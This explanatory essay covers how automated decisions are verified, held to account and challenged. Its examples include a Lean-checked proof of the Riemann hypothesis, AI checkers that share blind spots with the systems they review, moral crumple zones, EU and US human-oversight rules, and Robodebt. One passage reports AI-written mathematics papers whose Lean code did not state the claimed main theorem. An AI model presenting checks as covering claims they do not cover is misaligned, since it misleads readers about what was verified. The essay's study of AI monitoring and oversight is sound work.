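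Demirer and colleagues studied 872 American occupations and found that chains averaged only 1.45 steps. AI steps clustered modestly, with a step about 4 to 13 percentage points more likely to go to AI if the step just before or after it did. They relied on an AI model to put each occupation's tasks in order. Chains may be longer now, since METR has found rapid growth in the length of the software tasks that AI can complete.

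### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case of work that is very hard to do but easy to check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking so many steps by hand is impractical, so mathematicians use software such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs.

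On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

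The next day, Lean's users certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent programs accept every step of the proof.

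Computers can establish the last three, but people must establish the first, because no program can determine what mathematicians mean. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.

Readers can easily miss a gap between what someone claims and what a computer has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, and about 45 percent of them came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, looked at 290 theorems with such code. For about 38 of them, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper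 might have assumed that it did.

People can check a proof without understanding it. Two days after the release, a guide to the Riemann proof had reached 265 pages and still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). By then, the computer checks of the proof had finished with no errors. Catalini and colleagues similarly say that people can use a machine safely without knowing how it works, as long as they can verify its output.

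AI is also making this kind of checking easier. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), mathematicians who subscribe to a leading AI model can now formally verify their own papers. Computer checking has also spread to software. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what.

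Catalini and colleagues' claim that human time limits checking is partly true by definition, because they count automatic checks as machine work and reserve "verification" for whatever people still have to judge. These examples therefore don't contradict it. A more informative question is which tasks can be checked automatically. A benefits office could prove that its software never pays the same claim twice, because a programmer can state that property exactly. Before the office could prove that the software refuses only people who can "reasonably" be expected to work, someone would have to define "reasonably".

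### Hiring, strategy and sentencing

Decisions about people and organisations are at the other extreme, and slow feedback is only one of the reasons.

| | Mathematical proof | Hiring | Business strategy | Criminal sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the result appears | Within hours | After months or years | After years | After years |
| Effect of luck | None | Large | Very large | Large |
| What nobody sees | Nothing relevant | How rejected applicants would have done | What the other strategy would have earned | What another sentence would have led to |
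| What counts as success | A statement fixed in advance | Partly disputed | Profit, though over a disputed period | Disputed |

A strategist's skill can be hard to tell from luck, even over a whole career. Suppose a good strategist is right on 60 percent of big decisions and a bad one on 50 percent. Each might make ten such decisions in twenty years. The bad strategist has a 38 percent chance of getting at least six right, and the good one has a 37 percent chance of getting fewer than six right. A board that judged them by their records would often prefer the worse strategist.

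Even a long record of decisions doesn't show what would have happened if the other option had been chosen. If a company hires ten of a hundred applicants and eight do well, it doesn't learn how the other ninety would have done. A program that rejected the best twenty applicants could have the same record. When a benefits office pays a claimant who then stays at home, it can't observe whether that person would have found work without the payment. Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison of strict and lenient bail judges partly solved this problem, but it needed many similar cases, and a company deciding whether to buy a rival has only one.

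Sentencing is also hard to verify because people disagree about how much a sentence should punish, deter or reform. They would therefore disagree about whether it was right even if they knew all its effects. The cost formula can't represent this well because it assumes that the right answer eventually becomes known, which may never happen when the aim itself is disputed.

### When AI checks AI

If people are too slow to check machines, other machines could do it. How well this works depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose an AI system gets 10 percent of its outputs wrong and an AI checker misses 10 percent of errors. If the checker's misses are independent of the kind of error, only 1 percent of all outputs will be undetected errors.

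Now suppose half of the errors come from a blind spot that both systems share, such as a false claim that appears often in the text they learned from. The checker misses all of these and a tenth of the rest, so 5.5 percent of outputs are errors that get through. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot can't reduce that below 5 percent.

| AI checkers | Errors that get through, independent misses | Errors that get through, shared blind spot |
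|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 1% | 5.5% |
| Two | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| Three | 0.01% | 5.005% |

The shared blind spot also makes the system look better than it is. An independent checker would reject 9 percent of the outputs, while this one rejects only 4.5 percent. A firm that judged quality by the number of rejections would think its system made half as many errors as it does. Catalini and colleagues warn of this false confidence, but they assume that the errors are strongly correlated and do not measure the correlation. A firm could test its checker by planting known errors, but it could only test for blind spots it had already thought of.

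Developers can try to make the checker different from the system it checks. *AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) describes an AI research system in which an AI critic looks for flaws in each piece of work. The critic starts without the earlier conversation and, where possible, runs on a different model. Trials still exposed failures that better instructions could not easily fix, and the system keeps a person as the final judge. Different models learn from much of the same text, so changing the model may remove only some of the shared errors. A human judge may miss different errors, but helps only by examining the work.

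Computer-checked proofs show a better way to check output. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Anthropic's Claude Code to run their checks on a proof that Claude had helped to find. The verdicts came from programs that apply fixed rules of logic, so the checks were not circular. Those programs can have bugs, and Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that the number found spiked in 2026, after AI became good at looking for them. Mathematicians therefore use several checkers written by different people, hoping that a bug in one is not in another. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

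AI can reliably check AI when both must satisfy an outside standard, such as the rules of logic, a laboratory result or a bank balance. When the only standard is another model's opinion, agreement between the models is much weaker evidence that the output is correct. For example, if two doctors' reports conflict, two models may select the same one because both learned to favor longer reports.

### Whether the unverifiable zone can shrink

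Better measurement could move some decisions into the safe zone, for example by replacing a slow outcome with an early sign of it. If a benefits office judged decisions by whether claimants were in work after three months instead of four years, the cost of checking in the earlier example would fall from 80 to 5. But employment at three months might be a poor guide to employment at four years. A system rewarded for the three-month figure might also learn to favour claimants who would take any short job and soon fall ill again.

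Experiments can provide some of the missing information about the option not taken. The office could assign borderline claims at random to two review procedures and compare the results a year later. This would show which procedure works better on average, but not what would have happened to a particular claimant under the other one. A court could learn a great deal about the effects of prison terms by assigning them at random, but few people would accept that.

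Sampling also lets people estimate the error rate of a system that makes decisions too quickly for them to check each one. If experts examine 1,000 random decisions and find 20 wrong, the error rate is about 2 percent, give or take 0.9 percentage points, whether the system made a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million. The number of experts therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions. But a sample of 1,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of including a disastrous error that happens once in 100,000 decisions. The experts must also be able to recognise a wrong decision, which is the same difficulty that arises in checking slow tasks.

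Catalini and colleagues put much of their hope in simulation, which could let people practice checking and let machines explore options that nobody has tried. They acknowledge that if people could simulate a task perfectly, machines could do it, so this kind of practice can bring experts only up to the limit of what is already known. People also have to check the results of an imperfect simulation. For example, if a company simulates how a rival would respond to a price cut, the result is a forecast that someone has to compare with what real rivals do.

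These methods help when output is hard to check because results arrive late or depend on luck, and they help somewhat when no one can see what another choice would have produced. They help much less when people disagree about the aim. In the model, tasks that are easier to measure are also easier to automate, so better measurement would reduce both the work that can't be verified and the share of work done by people.

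### Whether people check themselves any better

How hard a decision is to verify doesn't depend on who made it. If the outcome takes four years to appear, it takes four years whether a program or a director made the decision. Several of Catalini and colleagues' examples of failed verification involve people. Chemists made thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, before anyone had verified its long-term effects, and financial analysts sold complex mortgage securities before the 2008 crash without a reliable way to test them.

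An office that can't tell whether its software's long-range forecasts are right can't tell whether its officials' forecasts are right either. If a decision is hard to check, that is a good reason to be careful with it, but a weak reason to give it to a person. The reason would be stronger if people's undetected errors were smaller or less harmful, but comparisons of specialists with formulas give little sign that they are smaller.

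A program's errors can come in much larger groups than people's. Suppose 100 officials share 10,000 claims, and 500 claims involve the same rare illness. If ten of the officials misjudge that illness, about 50 claimants get the wrong decision. A program that misjudges it gets all 500 wrong. The program may do no worse on average, since it may judge nine other illnesses correctly in every claim. But 500 identical errors are also easier to notice than 50 scattered among ten officials, and the office can correct the program once instead of retraining ten people.

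## Accountability: who answers when a machine decides

If a program misjudges a rare illness and wrongly refuses 500 benefit claims, fixing the program does not settle who owes the claimants an explanation, who pays for their lost income, or who should have found the fault sooner. A common objection to automated decisions is that a machine cannot be made to answer for such errors. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a page from a 1979 IBM training course that states the objection in those words and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The page's origin is uncertain. Someone found it among their father's work papers, a flood later destroyed it, and IBM's archivists could not locate a copy.

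Today's computers cannot be held accountable, because a program owns nothing, cannot go to prison and is not deterred by the threat of being replaced. But this rules out automated decisions only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, and organisations often separate the two. A minister answers to parliament for thousands of rulings that officials made, and a haulage company pays for the damage its drivers cause.

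Accountability has three purposes: to give reasons to someone entitled to them, such as a claimant or a parliament; to compensate people for harm; and to deter carelessness through the threat of sanctions. An arrangement can achieve one without the others, as when an insurer pays a claimant in full without explaining its decision.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. It starts from the principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by specifying in the manual how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

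A machine that learns while it works fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that adapts to traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs the company a lot of money. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A better programmer could not have removed such errors either, because the system learns by making them.

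Most of today's AI models learn little or nothing after their developers release them, so this part of the argument applies less directly to them. But Matthias also pointed out that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it, and that is still largely true.

Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check every output and take responsibility for it. His example is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He argues that if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the program. His argument holds for the remote clinic, but not for tasks where checking an answer takes much less work than producing it.

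A better objection is that the office that installs a program can control it without controlling each output. The office chooses how long to test the program, which claims to keep away from it and when to switch it off. Matthias dismisses error rates as an answer because a good average does not rule out a particular error. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. A hospital director who buys a scanner known to miss a tenth of tumours cannot know whose tumours it will miss, but could fairly be held responsible for buying it.

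The gap is therefore narrower than Matthias suggested. It remains where the developer and the operator both took reasonable care and the machine still did harm, but even then somebody can pay. Matthias notes that when a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost, and that taxes and insurance exist partly to spread such losses.

### When a sanction makes someone careful

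Deterrence depends on whether taking care is cheaper than risking the sanction. A decision-maker who considers only money will take care when

d × (h₀ − h₁) × F > c

where

- d is the chance that a harmful error leads to a sanction;
- h₀ is the chance of a harmful error without care;
- h₁ is the chance of a harmful error with care;
- F is the size of the sanction;
- c is the cost of taking care.

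Suppose a benefits contractor wrongly refuses 3 percent of claims, and a careful check costing $40 per claim would reduce this to 1 percent. Each wrongful refusal does $5,000 of harm, so the check prevents an average of $100 of harm per claim and is well worth its cost to society. But only one in ten wrongful refusals leads to a sanction.

| Sanction for each proven error | Average saving from the check, per claim | Does the contractor check? |
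|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $10 | No |
| $10,000 | $20 | No |
| $30,000 | $60 | Yes |
| $50,000 | $100 | Yes |

Suppose each error does $5,000 of harm and claimants prove only one error in ten. A contractor that only has to compensate those claimants will skip the check. To make the contractor bear the full expected harm, the sanction for each proven error would have to be $50,000. If every error came to light, $5,000 would be enough. Finding more errors can therefore deter carelessness as effectively as raising fines.

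The sanction also has to fall on someone who can reduce the harm and cares about the penalty. Deleting a faulty program may prevent its next error, but this is a repair and doesn't deter other programs. Training a program with a numerical penalty for errors may reduce them, but someone has to choose the penalty and pay for the training, and a company has little reason to do this well if the errors cost it nothing. The sanction must therefore reach an owner, developer or operator.

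### Whether companies and insurers can answer instead

A company is usually better able than a human decision-maker to compensate people harmed by a decision. Few officials or nurses could pay a million-dollar award, but a company or its insurer often can. Courts already make employers pay for their employees' negligence, and in many countries a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. A legislature could apply either rule to automated decisions.

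Deterrence is harder, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, and a safeguard that costs $200,000 a year would remove the risk. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a company with only $50 million in assets expects to lose $50,000 a year without the safeguard, so it has no financial reason to buy it.

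Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the company must insure against the whole $500 million, the insurer will charge at least $500,000 a year without the safeguard and far less with it, so the company saves money by buying the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place and how much it helps. If every customer pays the same premium, the company gains nothing from being careful. Car insurers can set premiums from millions of past accidents, but a new AI system may have no comparable record.

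When a public body such as a benefits office pays damages, the money comes from taxpayers, and the officials who chose the software may lose nothing. A sanction would have to affect their careers, for instance by making a named director answer for the system to an auditor or a parliamentary committee. That director would need the authority to delay or withdraw the software, but would not need to decide any claims.

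A company or office that keeps adequate records can give reasons for decisions no person made. But the records may show which documents a neural network received and what it recommended without showing why. A spokesperson could then give an accurate history of a case and still be unable to explain its result.

For ordinary decisions whose harm money can repair, liability and insurance can thus provide most of the accountability that, according to the IBM page, requires a human decision-maker. They are weaker when the harm is a death or a wrongful imprisonment, and no insurer could pay for a nuclear war. A rich company might treat damages for deaths as a running cost, which is one reason criminal law also punishes individuals.

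### The person who takes the blame

Putting a person into an automated process can make accountability worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

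One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the same year as the IBM page. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, so cooling water drained away. The operators had no instrument that showed the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. But managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

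Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The nose was soon so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors.

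In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. A safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed. Uber soon settled with relatives of the victim, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. They did charge the safety driver, who had little influence over the car's design. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

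The operators in these cases did make mistakes, and Elish does not claim otherwise. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Not every failure produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of investigation had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Because Elish chose a few famous accidents, her cases show that blame can be misplaced but not how often this happens.

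Misplaced blame is also inefficient under the deterrence formula. If an operator has almost no chance of preventing an accident, h₀ − h₁ is close to zero for them, and even a severe sanction will prevent very little harm. A company that expects the operator to take the blame also has less reason to redesign the controls.

### Laws that require a person

Some laws nevertheless require human involvement. The European Union's AI Act does so for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the rule on human oversight, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to

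- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- remain aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore or reverse it in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

These duties add to the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, record keeping and cybersecurity, which are listed in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

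Article 14 requires human oversight proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A benefits office might comply by having trained staff monitor the software and intervene when something looks wrong. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

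The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law published that July postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the difficulties with the rules partly to late technical standards and to national authorities' delays in setting up the bodies and procedures needed to assess compliance.

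Some American states have stricter rules for health insurance. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. The laws thus require human review where a mistake would hurt the patient, but still let software approve treatments by itself, the decisions that patients are least likely to dispute.

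A clinician's name on a refusal does not prove that the clinician considered the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process. If the figure is right, a law that required only a doctor's signature would not have prevented this. Arizona's requirement of individual review is stronger, but a regulator could enforce it only with records of how long reviewers spend on each request and what they open.

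Only a political commitment covers the gravest decision, the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to keep that decision under human control. Their statement is not a treaty, and it does not mention the warning systems that would inform the decision. A person has corrected such a system at least once. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Nuclear war is the clearest case where compensation and later punishment would be useless, so the only protection is to prevent the mistake.

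### Whether human review works

A legal duty to involve a person in a decision achieves little if people cannot do what the law requires. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and compared them with the evidence on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use and by shifting responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff.

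Recent experiments support the first part of that critique. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. They missed errors that they had recently learned to look for, although their scores would have fallen much further if they had simply copied the advice.

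The trial was small, and advice in real use may be wrong in far fewer than half of cases. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better unaided.

In another 2025 experiment, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them up to about 90 percent of the time. An employer relying on such reviewers would have removed very little of the bias. But the participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and professional recruiters who expected to answer for their choices might be more careful.

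Human review can sometimes improve a machine's decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose accuracy when the AI was better.

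Human review can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a program gets 200 of 10,000 claims wrong. A reviewer catches half of these errors but also wrongly overturns 1 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions. That leaves 100 old errors and adds 98 new ones, so review reduces the total by only two. If the program improves and makes 100 errors, the same reviewer leaves 50 and adds 99, for a total of 149. Review now increases the number of errors, though it could still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are much more harmful than those it adds.

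Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that its planned form of oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review its case. Planting known errors can test human reviewers as well as AI checkers. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. A benefits office could add wrong decisions to its reviewers' queues and count how many they catch, as long as it removed the planted decisions before it sent any letters.

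### Loosening review in stages: Utah

A pilot in Utah reduces human review as experience accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions in October 2026 without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks only a weekly sample.

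In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, but later can only correct one that has already gone out. In the last stage, most prescriptions never reach a physician, so the process is fully automated for those patients and the review mainly measures how well the system works.

The early stages are a small sample, so they can reveal common errors but will probably miss rare ones. Even after 500 prescriptions without a mistake, the true error rate could still be about 0.6 percent. Utah has limited this danger by starting with mild treatments for a condition that is rarely serious. The same thresholds would be much less reassuring for drugs that can kill.

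An earlier Utah scheme lets an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance that covers its AI. An injured patient may therefore have someone to claim compensation from even when no doctor made the decision.

### Disputed responsibility: the Minab school strike

It can be hard to establish what part a machine or a person played in a decision, especially in war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The article also reports that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

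The causes of the strike are disputed. Newsweek describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) says Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. It adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

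These statements could all be true. A person might have approved the strike based on an old record that the software passed on correctly. If Newsweek's figure is right, the campaign struck a target every 86 seconds on average, but this does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams may have worked at once. An investigator would need to know what the approving officer saw, whether any warning reached them, and whether they had the time and authority to refuse.

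Newsweek reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. Until it does, the public has no official explanation to judge. If the cause turns out to be an outdated record, punishing only the officer who approved the strike would create a moral crumple zone and give the people who maintain the target lists no new reason to keep them current.

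### What remains when a task needs someone's authority

In a benefits office, much less is at stake in each decision, but the person who signs it could end up in a similar position. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) examines the tasks in 283,484 job adverts from the UK civil service. Eight AI models estimated how much of each task current AI could perform, and the average for the workforce was about 36 percent. In one exercise, another AI model redesigned 80 teams, with 1,256 posts between them, after each team lost one post.

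The researchers told this model to leave a task with people if it required "a specific person's accountability or legal authority", physical presence, trust built through a continuing relationship, or judgement on a disputed value. The idea that authority keeps work with people was therefore an assumption in the instructions, not a finding.

The results suggest that the protected part may be small. The model marked 9.2 percent of the teams' working hours as work that AI could take over, in addition to the work removed along with the lost posts. It then added human work 541 times to fill the spare time. Of these additions, 39 percent involved checking AI output or handling cases AI could not, while only 12 percent rested on accountability or legal authority.

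The instructions also required the model to describe each addition as only the part that a person must do. In one example, an official reviews a determination drafted by AI and formally approves or rejects it, instead of determining eligibility. The model had to count only the time for the review and signature. The official would still legally make the decision, but nearly everything they knew about the case might come from the draft.

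The redesign also changed who would sign. Junior posts fell by 13.6 percent and middle-ranking posts by 6.7 percent, while senior posts rose by 1.5 percent. Little accountability or decision-making power was one of the model's most common reasons for removing a post. Ledingham and colleagues warn that cutting junior posts may erode the experience needed to oversee AI, the same loss of training that occurs in Ide's model.

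One AI model generated these proposals from job adverts. No managers have tested them, and the civil service has not adopted them. Even the new checking work may not stay with people. A separate AI model estimated that current AI could do about half of each checking task on average. If AI took over the rest of the checking too, the official would only give final approval, but would still be blamed for whatever they approved.

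## Contestability: the right to challenge a decision and have it changed

Blaming the official who signed a wrong refusal does nothing for the claimant, who needs the refusal reversed before the next rent payment. In the United States, the constitutional principle of due process requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property, and since 1970 courts there have treated many welfare benefits as property. Other countries have similar principles under other names. A successful challenge has five steps:

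1. The person gets notice of the decision, and of the right to challenge it, early enough to act.
2. The person learns the grounds, meaning the facts and the rule behind the decision.
3. The person has a chance to answer with evidence or arguments.
4. A reviewer considers the answer and is able to depart from the first result.
5. If the challenge succeeds, somebody provides a remedy by correcting the decision and making up for the harm.

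Each step depends on the earlier ones. A claimant who never learns that the office counted an old job as a current one won't know to bring the dismissal letter to a hearing.

### Where automation breaks a challenge

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes American government software that made decisions hard to challenge at every step. Benefit systems in California and Texas cut off some people's payments without telling them first. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules they had applied, so their notices could explain little about the reasons for a decision. A federal system for tracing parents who owed child support attributed a $206,000 debt to the wrong man, who needed a lawyer and more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake.

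Officials in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised the software's decisions, but vast numbers of errors got through. Citron expects hearing officers to trust computers too much as well. American law disqualifies a hearing officer who has a personal or financial interest in a case, but not one who assumes the computer must be right.

Colorado's system shows how the remedy can fail. Between September 2004 and April 2007, its programmers coded more than 900 incorrect rules. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. Newspapers reported the error, but the programmers took about two years to fix it. Meanwhile, caseworkers typed in false data to get correct results, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system's faults.

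A claimant who suspects that the program itself is wrong may need an expert to examine it. American courts decide whether to allow such extra procedure with a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh what the person stands to lose, how much the procedure would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. Citron argues that this test goes wrong when a court applies it to one claim at a time, because correcting a program once corrects it for everybody. An expert's examination is worth its cost when

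q × L × N > C

where

- q is the chance that the expert finds a fault;
- L is the loss that correcting it would prevent in each claim;
- N is the number of claims the fault affects;
- C is the cost of the examination.

Suppose the examination costs $50,000, the chance of finding a fault is 20 percent, and each affected claimant stands to lose $3,000. For one claimant the expected benefit is $600, so a court would refuse. If the fault affects 2,000 claims, the expected benefit is $1.2 million. The expected benefit exceeds the cost once the fault affects 84 claims.

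Citron wrote about programs made of explicit rules, which an expert could read. Nobody can read a neural network this way, but an expert can submit the same claim repeatedly, changing one fact each time, and see which changes alter the result.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals need a legal right to challenge AI decisions in addition to rules for testing and auditing the systems. They classify such rights in two ways. A law can spell out the procedure in advance or leave the details to whoever applies it. It can also guarantee only a process, or tie the process to particular grounds on which a challenge should succeed. A benefits law could take any of these forms:

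| | Procedure set in advance | Procedure left open |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | "The office must answer a challenge within 30 days." | "Claimants may contest a decision." |
| Process and grounds | "The office must cancel, within 30 days, any debt that payslips disprove." | "Claimants may contest an inaccurate debt." |

A vague right lets the office decide how little it has to do. A detailed one is harder to evade but may not fit unusual cases. Under American credit card law, for example, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge, and the card company must settle the matter within 90 days and may not collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

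### Robodebt: a false debt from a correct average

In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how it worked:

1. Take a person's total wages for a year from tax records.
2. Divide the total by the 26 fortnights in a year.
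3. Compare this average with what the person reported earning in each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average is higher, invite the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to prove it, demand repayment.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the second half.

| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
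|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Earnings assumed by Robodebt | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

The annual total is right, but the figure for every fortnight is wrong. The person truthfully reported no earnings while on benefit, so they seem to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the scheme would calculate that the person was entitled to only A$100 a fortnight and had been overpaid A$450. Over 13 fortnights, that creates a false debt of A$5,850.

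Income averaging works only for people whose earnings hardly change. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the researcher Peter Whiteford estimates that only about 3 to 10 percent of recipients have stable income over a year.

Robodebt gave people a chance to answer, but it reversed the burden of proof. Compliance officers had previously examined each file and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the tax figure themselves or have a debt raised automatically, possibly with a 10 percent penalty, according to passages of the official inquiry's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from employers they had left years earlier.

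*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued roughly 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's conclusion that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight, but an annual total cannot show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The social services department had received legal advice to this effect in 2014, before the scheme began, but the 2015 proposal to Cabinet mentioned neither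 income averaging nor the legal problem.

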